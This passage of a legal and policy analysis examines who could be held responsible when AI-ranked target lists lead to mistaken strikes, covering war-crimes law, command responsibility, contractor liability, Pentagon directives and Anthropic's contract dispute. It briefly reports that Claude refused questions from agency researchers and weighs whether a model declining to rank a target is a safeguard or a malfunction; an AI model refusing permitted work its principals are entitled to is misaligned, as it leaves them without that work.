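Not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. Rona's example is a camp commander who denies prisoners of war their right to have musical instruments. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, an attack on a civilian object is a crime only if it is intentional. An officer who sincerely believes that a clinic is a barracks does not intend to attack a clinic.

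Failing to take precautions is not a separate crime in the statute either. Rona, who helped draft the document setting out the elements of the statute's crimes, recalls that the drafters deliberately left it out because they thought the standard was too vague for criminal punishment.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk. The ICTY held in its 2003 *Galić* judgment that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts "willfully", the term the protocol uses. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, relies on this line of cases. More than 100 American experts similarly said in April 2026 that the Minab strike could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. The US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. Just Security likewise concludes that even gross negligence falls short of the Rome Statute's requirement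 of intent and knowledge. An officer's guilt could therefore depend on which court hears the case.

The cases on recklessness also fit the clinic poorly. Kumar quotes the jurist Antonio Cassese's example of someone who shells a town despite a high and unjustifiable risk to civilians. That person knows civilians live there, whereas the officer with the ranked list may know only that some entries on such lists are wrong.

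It is unclear whether that general knowledge is enough. If 2 percent of 300 entries are wrong and the errors are independent, the officer can be 98 percent confident in each entry, but the list has a 99.8 percent chance of containing at least one error. Courts normally judge attacks one at a time, and 98 percent confidence in a single target looks reasonable. Approving the whole list without checking it means accepting about six wrong strikes, which looks much more like recklessness, particularly if a few hours of review would have found most of them. The case for recklessness is stronger with a known error rate of 10 percent, which Israeli officers described for Lavender.

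Bo rightly argues that a gross failure to verify, though not itself a war crime, can be evidence of what a person knew or was willing to risk. The UN mission on Iran reached a similar view when it found that the failure at Minab went beyond negligence. Bo goes further and writes that the failures there were so obvious that it would be hard to argue that those responsible did not intend or accept the result. The public evidence does not support that stronger claim, since officials have said that the staff were sure of their intelligence.

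A machine's ranking complicates this proof because it gives the officer a reason for the mistaken belief. Coco's *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency* distinguishes trusting a machine despite contrary information from trusting it so much that vigilance drops. This matters in court because an officer who overrode a visible warning had notice of the risk, while one who had stopped looking for warnings may honestly have known of none. The second officer's excessive trust can then become part of the defence, even though it made the strike more likely.

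American military law sets a lower threshold for dereliction of duty, an offense under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. A prosecutor must prove that the officer had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, whether through negligence or intent. Just Security considers this the most realistic charge for Minab because it does not require intent to hit civilians. For the clinic, the case would depend on what the procedure required. Dereliction is simple to prove if the rules told officers to open the file and the log shows that this one did not, but if the rules required only a look at the ranking, the fault lies with whoever wrote them.

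Rona also thinks prosecutors could use the US War Crimes Act, which incorporates a 1907 rule requiring "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings as far as possible. The rule lists hospitals but not schools, so it would fit the clinic better than the Minab school. Just Security reads the act more narrowly, as a law against murder, mutilation and intentional serious injury. Rona cites no case in which a court has applied the act to a mistaken bombing. He adds that no time limit applies when a war crime causes death, so a future administration could still prosecute.

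### Superiors who set the pace or cut the checks

Rona thinks the people who made the policies behind a strike may be easier to prosecute than those who carried it out. A junior officer who follows orders is liable only if they knew the orders were unlawful or the orders were manifestly unlawful. An order to strike a supposed barracks is not manifestly unlawful. A superior has more options and more time.

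Under Article 86 of the protocol, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to expect it, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent it. The Rome Statute has a similar rule, but a military commander is liable if they should have known, while a civilian superior must have known or consciously disregarded clear information. Just Security applies the stricter civilian test to commanders. A defence secretary would probably argue for the civilian standard.

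Both rules depend on someone else's wrongdoing. Under the Rome Statute, that wrongdoing must be a crime, so if the officer made an honest mistake about the clinic, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. The protocol uses the broader term "breach", which can include a failure to verify, but it leaves open whether the penalty is criminal or disciplinary. A prosecutor could avoid the problem by charging the commander for their own part in planning the attack, though the dispute over recklessness would then return. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that judges adapt command responsibility and accessory liability to decision-support systems. It rejects strict liability, which would punish commanders without proof of fault.

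The prosecutor would also have to prove that the superior's decision contributed to the strike. Kumar points to cuts in civilian-harm teams and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's attacks on "stupid" rules of engagement as possible evidence of wider recklessness. Rona agrees that Hegseth's words could count against him, but only if someone can show that they led to changed rules and that those rules led to the strike on the school. Bloomberg could not establish whether the specialists lost in the cuts would have raised doubts about the Minab target, so the evidence of causation is incomplete.

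Ranking software can make a superior's knowledge easier to prove. A commander who receives daily figures on approvals knows how quickly staff are working. If an audit reports that 2 percent of entries are stale and the commander keeps a one-minute review limit, the audit is evidence that they accepted the risk. This gives commanders a reason not to order audits, which could be used as evidence against them. Courts could reduce this incentive by treating the failure to test a system as a failure to verify targets.

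### Analysts who maintained the data

An analyst who wrote "barracks" when soldiers lived there was correct. The failure was that nobody changed the entry after the soldiers left. To convict a service member of dereliction under Article 92, a prosecutor would have to establish who had the duty to review the record, what they knew and why they did not act. Article 92 does not cover civilian analysts, so many people in an intelligence agency could not be charged under it.

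Some testimony suggests that more of the blame for Minab belongs to senior staff. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who said in a Sky documentary that developed targets were supposed to be revalidated every three to five years. He said analysts routinely warned senior staff that records had gone years without review, and that leaders considered the level of maintenance acceptable. If this one former employee's account is right, the analysts lacked the time or authority to correct the records, and the warnings would be evidence that their superiors knew of the risk.

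In the clinic case, the model could break the link between the analyst and the harm. Suppose the analyst correctly recorded the date of the last review, but the model's summary omitted it. The officer would not have been told how old the information was, even though the analyst had reported it honestly. Investigators would need both the original entry and the summary to discover this.

### Companies that supplied the software

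The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies. A company's employee could in principle be an accessory, but only if someone else committed a crime and the employee knowingly helped. Supplying a general ranking tool that an officer later used by mistake would not normally meet that test. An employee might meet it by continuing to tune a system for a unit they knew was deliberately bombing civilians.

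A claim for damages faces different obstacles. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. Under the last condition, a software company would have a weaker defence if it knew that its summaries tended to drop review dates and did not warn the military. Claimants would still have to get past secrecy rules and other legal protections for combat operations.

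To show that the product was defective, a claimant would need evidence of a fault, such as a model update that moved old entries up the list. A high ranking is not enough, because a model that receives the word "barracks" and ranks a barracks highly may have worked as the customer specified. The contract and the company's terms of use can help show who agreed to check the data, but they do not release the state from its own duties.

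### Whether machines open a responsibility gap

In the clinic case, perhaps nobody committed a crime. The analyst's entry was once true, the model has no legal duties, the company sold what the military ordered, and the officer believed the list. Critics call this a responsibility gap. They first made the argument about autonomous weapons, where people may have little control over a particular attack. Scharf and Bazzy extend it to decision support and warn of an "accountability chasm", citing the war in Gaza as an example.

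The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that human soldiers also leave an accountability gap when they kill civilians by accident. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, summarises his view as being that a gap caused by machines is a concern only if it is larger than the one left by human soldiers.

The American record supports Heller's point that the problem is old. In 2015, a US aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz without any language model being involved. Investigators found that some personnel had failed to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military said the strike was not a war crime because that label is typically reserved for intentional acts, and it imposed only minor discipline. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024) opens with this case and proposes legal responsibility for recklessness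 and reforms to the system that produces such errors.

Software can still widen the gap in responsibility, because approving more strikes at the same error rate leads to more deaths that may count as honest mistakes. Responsibility is also harder to trace when an output depends on many datasets and several models. Rona adds that people who are unlikely to answer for an error have less incentive to prevent it. These are reasons to expect a larger gap, but nobody has measured whether it has grown.

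State responsibility remains in all these cases, but enforcing it is difficult. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, and it has no jurisdiction over Minab because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. The protocol provides for a fact-finding commission, but since the United States has not joined the protocol either, an inquiry would need US consent. The commission also cannot publish its findings unless all the parties ask it to. Some other countries could, if their laws allow it, prosecute Americans who travel abroad. Rona thinks any accountability for Minab is unlikely.

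An effective national investigation would not need a foreign court. Customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of war crimes by their forces, and Pentagon rules require it too. Boothby says such an inquiry should be independent of the people involved, consider all relevant information whatever its classification, and publish its reasoning as far as security allows. The Minab inquiry has an outside leader, but its result remains unpublished. It is also administrative, and Kumar notes that earlier administrative inquiries did not investigate strikes as possible war crimes.

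In the known cases, secrecy and reluctance to prosecute have been greater obstacles to holding someone legally responsible than any property of a machine. A decision made with a model could even be easier to reconstruct than one made in a conversation between two officers, provided the military keeps the records and lets an investigator see them.

### Four versions of the clinic strike

The same 50-second approval can lead to different conclusions, depending on what investigators find. The table gives the likely outcomes under the tests above.

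| What investigators find | The state | The approving officer | The commander who set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list looked normal, and staff had months to check it | Probably failed to verify | No war crime; dereliction if the rules required opening the file | Possible dereliction for leaving out the check |
| The officer dismissed a warning that the entry was ten years old | Probably failed to verify | Strong case for dereliction; recklessness arguable before some courts | Depends on whether they knew officers were ignoring warnings |
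| An audit had found many stale entries, and the commander kept a one-minute limit | Probably failed to verify | Weak case if they followed the procedure and knew nothing of the audit | Strongest case for dereliction or recklessness |
| Sensors indicated a missile launch from the site within minutes | Possibly no violation | Probably no offence | Probably no offence, unless earlier neglect caused the error |

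The model ranks the clinic fourth in every version. That ranking affects the outcome only through what people knew about it and did with it.

### What an investigator would need

Boothby insists that an inquiry judge people on the information they had at the time. That is difficult if staff correct a database entry after a strike and the correction overwrites the original. The system should therefore save a copy of everything relevant at the moment of approval:

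- **Data sources and dates.** The original entry, its last review, any newer image or report in the system, and any source that staff left out. These records bear on what was feasible and on whether an analyst's doubts reached the people deciding.
- **Model version.** The exact model, its settings and the date of its last update. Without them, nobody can test whether a fault in the product or a change of supplier moved the clinic up the list.
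- **Prompt and output.** The full request, the files the model received and its complete answer. A request for "the ten most dangerous sites" may produce a different list from a request for sites with recent evidence of military use.
- **The ranking as displayed.** The order, scores, warnings and dates on the officer's screen. A warning two clicks away is weaker evidence of knowledge than one beside the approval button.
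- **Changes made by people.** Who altered a weight, removed a warning, moved an entry or set a time limit, and what reason they gave.
- **Time spent.** When the officer opened the entry, which evidence they viewed and when they approved it, together with the number of other targets waiting.

Running the model again cannot replace the saved output, because the model's answers vary. A hundred new runs would show how often the model ranks the clinic near the top, but not what the officer saw that morning.

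Bo suggests decision logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, possibly using blockchain technology. An entry could still be false when first made, and an investigator would still need permission to read the logs. The people whom the records might incriminate would also have to decide to keep them. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre scrapped a records database.

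## Rules set by governments and AI companies

The rules that apply before a strike come mostly from armed forces' own directives and their contracts with suppliers, while courts and investigators judge the strike afterwards. Few of these directives and contracts were written with ranked target lists in mind.

### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

The main American rule on machines and the use of force is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each attack. A gun that defends a ship against missiles may need only an operator who can switch it off, while a weapon that searches for and attacks vehicles near a town would need closer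 control. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and does not list the evidence a person must see. Allies word their standards differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three formulations among Australia's coalition partners, so officers working on a shared target list could be following different standards.

The directive also requires developers to test weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who try to defeat them, and to give trained operators displays they can readily understand. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need these approvals.

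These rules apply only to weapons, since the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Its glossary mentions prioritising targets as something a semi-autonomous weapon may do while an operator keeps the final choice. The directive therefore covers a missile battery that ranks approaching aircraft, but probably not a headquarters platform that ranks buildings, because the platform itself doesn't fire anything.

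Even if the directive covered such platforms, it might not apply to a case like Minab. It is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which the 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined as force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. That definition fits a stray missile much better than a wrong database entry. The crews at Minab hit the building they meant to hit, although a lawyer could argue that the strike was still unintended because they meant to hit a naval facility.

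CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's testing and display requirements would then apply to tools like Maven. This would also slow updates, since the directive requires testing of changes to systems already in service, and Maven has changed dozens of times since Minab. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the definitions.

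Ranking software falls under the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. In 2023 Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official and a co-author of the aircraft-identification experiment, told reporters that the guidelines apply to any system that uses AI, "whether a weapon system or not", according to Breaking Defense. But the guidelines have little force. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the guidelines are "a memo" and not a department instruction.

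Her team surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to establish how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

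### The 2026 strategy and the delayed revision

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that called for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". It gave contracting staff 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording to AI contracts and set a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. One of the strategy's priority projects is to build AI agents for battle management and decision support, a kind of software that Directive 3000.09 largely does not cover.

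President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. In July, Tan described the update as pending, and no credible report of a revised text had appeared by early December.

The memorandum applies to all AI in national security, including software that ranks targets. It requires testing and gives officials 120 days to draw up standard test methods. However, it defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". A model that ranks a site as a barracks because an outdated file lists it as one could pass a test based on that definition, unless the testers require the model to detect outdated records.

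Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, assess a memorandum that places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The privacy group EPIC objects that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Senator Ruben Gallego worried about how quickly the Pentagon's directive was being rewritten. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week after the memorandum, he asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new directive shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). His questions mostly concern weapons and, according to his office, include friendly fire and the safety of civilians in host countries.

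Congress could close the gap for decision support. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This applies the directive's phrase to planning, where target ranking happens. The draft does not explain what such judgment involves, so it could be read as requiring an officer to examine the evidence for each target or only to click to approve it.

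The draft would also write some of the directive's testing rules for autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that the House and Senate were still negotiating the final bill, so none of this was binding at that point. Apart from this bill, Congress's known response to Minab has mainly been letters asking for the findings.

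### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. In the talks that followed, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic sought assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop both limits, and it refused.

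Neither refusal covered target ranking with human approval. Staff who have Claude sort a list of sites in Iran, with an officer approving each entry, are not operating a fully autonomous weapon or conducting domestic surveillance. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, staff could still have entered the Minab site into Maven and approved it in the same way.

The Pentagon argues that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses lawful tools, because voters can remove a president but not a company's board. A military that relies on several suppliers could also face different limits from each, and a company might change its terms during a war. NSPM-11 therefore directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts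 with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though waivers of up to a year are available.

Democratic control is a good reason for the government to have the last word on military policy, but a weaker reason to make a company sell on terms it rejects, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else. The argument also assumes that elected officials set limits. At present, most of the limits are in a directive that the executive can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

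Anthropic argues that today's best models make too many mistakes to select and attack targets without a person. Because this argument is about current technology, better test results could answer it, and it leaves the company free to support the military in other ways. But models are just as unreliable when they advise an officer, and could still mark a school as a target. Allowing decision support while refusing autonomous attacks makes sense only if the officer catches enough of the errors. That takes time and evidence, which a contract with a model supplier does not usually guarantee.

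### The supply-chain label in court

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, barring its products from Pentagon contracts. This label had mainly been used against hostile or compromised suppliers. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, with opposite results. The table draws on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

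| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was the label retaliation for the company's public statements? | Yes | No |
| Result | 27 August: unlawful, with a permanent injunction | 25 September: upheld by two votes to one |

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the appeals court's reasoning. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The majority found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. It did not require a hostile motive, though the dissenting judge thought the law did. According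 to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed government version of Claude, and the company had resolved the earlier refusals. The majority still considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

The ruling matters for targeting because a model's refusal can be a malfunction or a safeguard. If a model declines to rank a building because one document calls it a clinic, it may have prevented a strike on a working clinic or protected a missile launcher parked inside. The military can avoid depending on the supplier's choice by deciding in advance which contradictions suspend an entry on the target list and who may override the suspension.

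On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny reports. The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the California injunction and the Washington ruling both stand, so the Pentagon can exclude Claude under one law but not the other.

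### Terms with OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic on 27 February. The wording OpenAI published permits all lawful purposes, but bars using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed. At that time, Directive 3000.09 called for appropriate human judgment but did not require human control of every attack, so the clause may exclude fewer weapons than it appears to. News reports said that xAI accepted an "all lawful use" standard in February and that Google agreed to similar terms in April.

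The published OpenAI clause also does not restrict target ranking with human approval. Changing suppliers may therefore have changed how a model ranks a list, but there is no public evidence that it changed whether staff may ask for a ranking.

OpenAI and Anthropic cited their public usage rules in reply to the Vals study, but such rules contain little about military customers, who may have separate terms. A company can suspend a public account for breaking its rules, but it may be unable to see what an officer types on a classified network. In that case it relies on the contract, the customer's own reports and any refusals it has trained into the model.

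### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. When its 2026 sessions opened in March, the group had a working text but had not agreed on whether the result should be binding. The group decides by consensus, so one government can block a text.

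The working text described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human operator intervening in those tasks. That description does not apply if an officer approves each entry on a machine-ranked list. A separate General Assembly process, which began with a resolution in December 2024, covers military AI more broadly and can include decision support. Its resolutions do not bind states.

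Widening the weapons talks to include decision support would cover the software armed forces already use most. It would also make agreement harder, because states would have to discuss how their headquarters choose targets, which they keep secret. Inspectors would also find it harder to establish whether military staff had used a language model to sort a spreadsheet than to examine a weapon in a warehouse.

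### Five proposals compared

The proposals for new rules address different failures:

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Who objects, or probably would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before use | Nobody outside the military knows how often a model misranks real files | Delay, and access to secret files for testers | Officials who want new models in service within weeks |
| Audit logs | Investigators cannot reconstruct a ranking | Secure access and people to read the logs | Staff and commanders whom the records could incriminate |
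| Limits on tempo | Staff approve targets faster than they can check them | Fewer strikes a day | Commanders who want an overwhelming first assault |
| Procurement conditions | Supplier and military each expect the other to check the data | Higher prices and perhaps fewer bidders | The Pentagon, if a supplier sets the conditions |
| A ban on autonomous weapons | A weapon attacks without a person's decision | Weapons that could work when the enemy jams radio links | The United States and Russia, among others |

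A useful test of ranking software would need files with known answers. Preparing 200 wrong entries and 200 correct ones, at four person-hours each, would take 1,600 hours, or 200 eight-hour shifts. If a model flagged 160 of the 200 wrong entries, its measured success rate would be 80 percent, with a plausible range of 74 to 85 percent. Testers could reuse the files for every new model as long as nobody leaked them. Time is the greater difficulty, because a thorough six-week test would miss the strategy's 30-day goal. The Pentagon could give new models to logistics staff within 30 days and to targeting staff after the test.

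Logs take up little storage space. Even if each file were as long as the material in Anthropic's targeting evaluation, the text of 1,000 target files would take up less than 300 megabytes, though images would add much more. The Pentagon already requires similar records for software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that guidance that took effect in September treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires teams to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. The guidance does not cover target lists. Before a strike, a log is useful only if someone reads it during the campaign and can stop a careless practice.

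Limiting the pace of strikes is the most direct way to address rushed approval. Tying the number of new fixed targets to the staff available would work better than setting a minimum review time, which an officer could wait out without opening the file. If each building took four hours to vet, twenty reviewers on duty around the clock could vet 120 a day. A commander who wanted to strike 300 would have to find more reviewers or wait. Launchers about to fire would need an exemption, which would tempt staff to label other targets urgent. Supporters of fast campaigns would also object that a slower first day gives the enemy time to hide weapons and shoot back, which is true for some targets.

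A contract can settle who checks the intelligence, a question on which Palantir and some Central Command staff had different views in the Minab case. It could also state which warnings the software gives, require the supplier to report known weaknesses and let the military export its logs. NSPM-11 already bans unapproved changes, which should stop a supplier from quietly replacing a model and reordering the target list. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the appeals court's interpretation could apply to other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with military requirements. A supplier that wanted to forbid unchecked target ranking would now have to consider that risk.

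Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and that regulates the rest. Such a treaty could stop governments from removing the human who approves targets. But unless its standard of control applied to decision-support systems, it would still allow that person to approve a target in 20 seconds with no evidence. The United States and Russia both voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2025.

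A ban on all AI in targeting would cover ranked lists, but it would also remove tools that compare old records with new images and find the school. A narrower ban could stop software from nominating a building or raising its rank, but still let it hold an entry back for checking. Armed forces would then lose some of the speed that led them to buy the software, and they would probably demand exceptions for missile launchers and other mobile targets.
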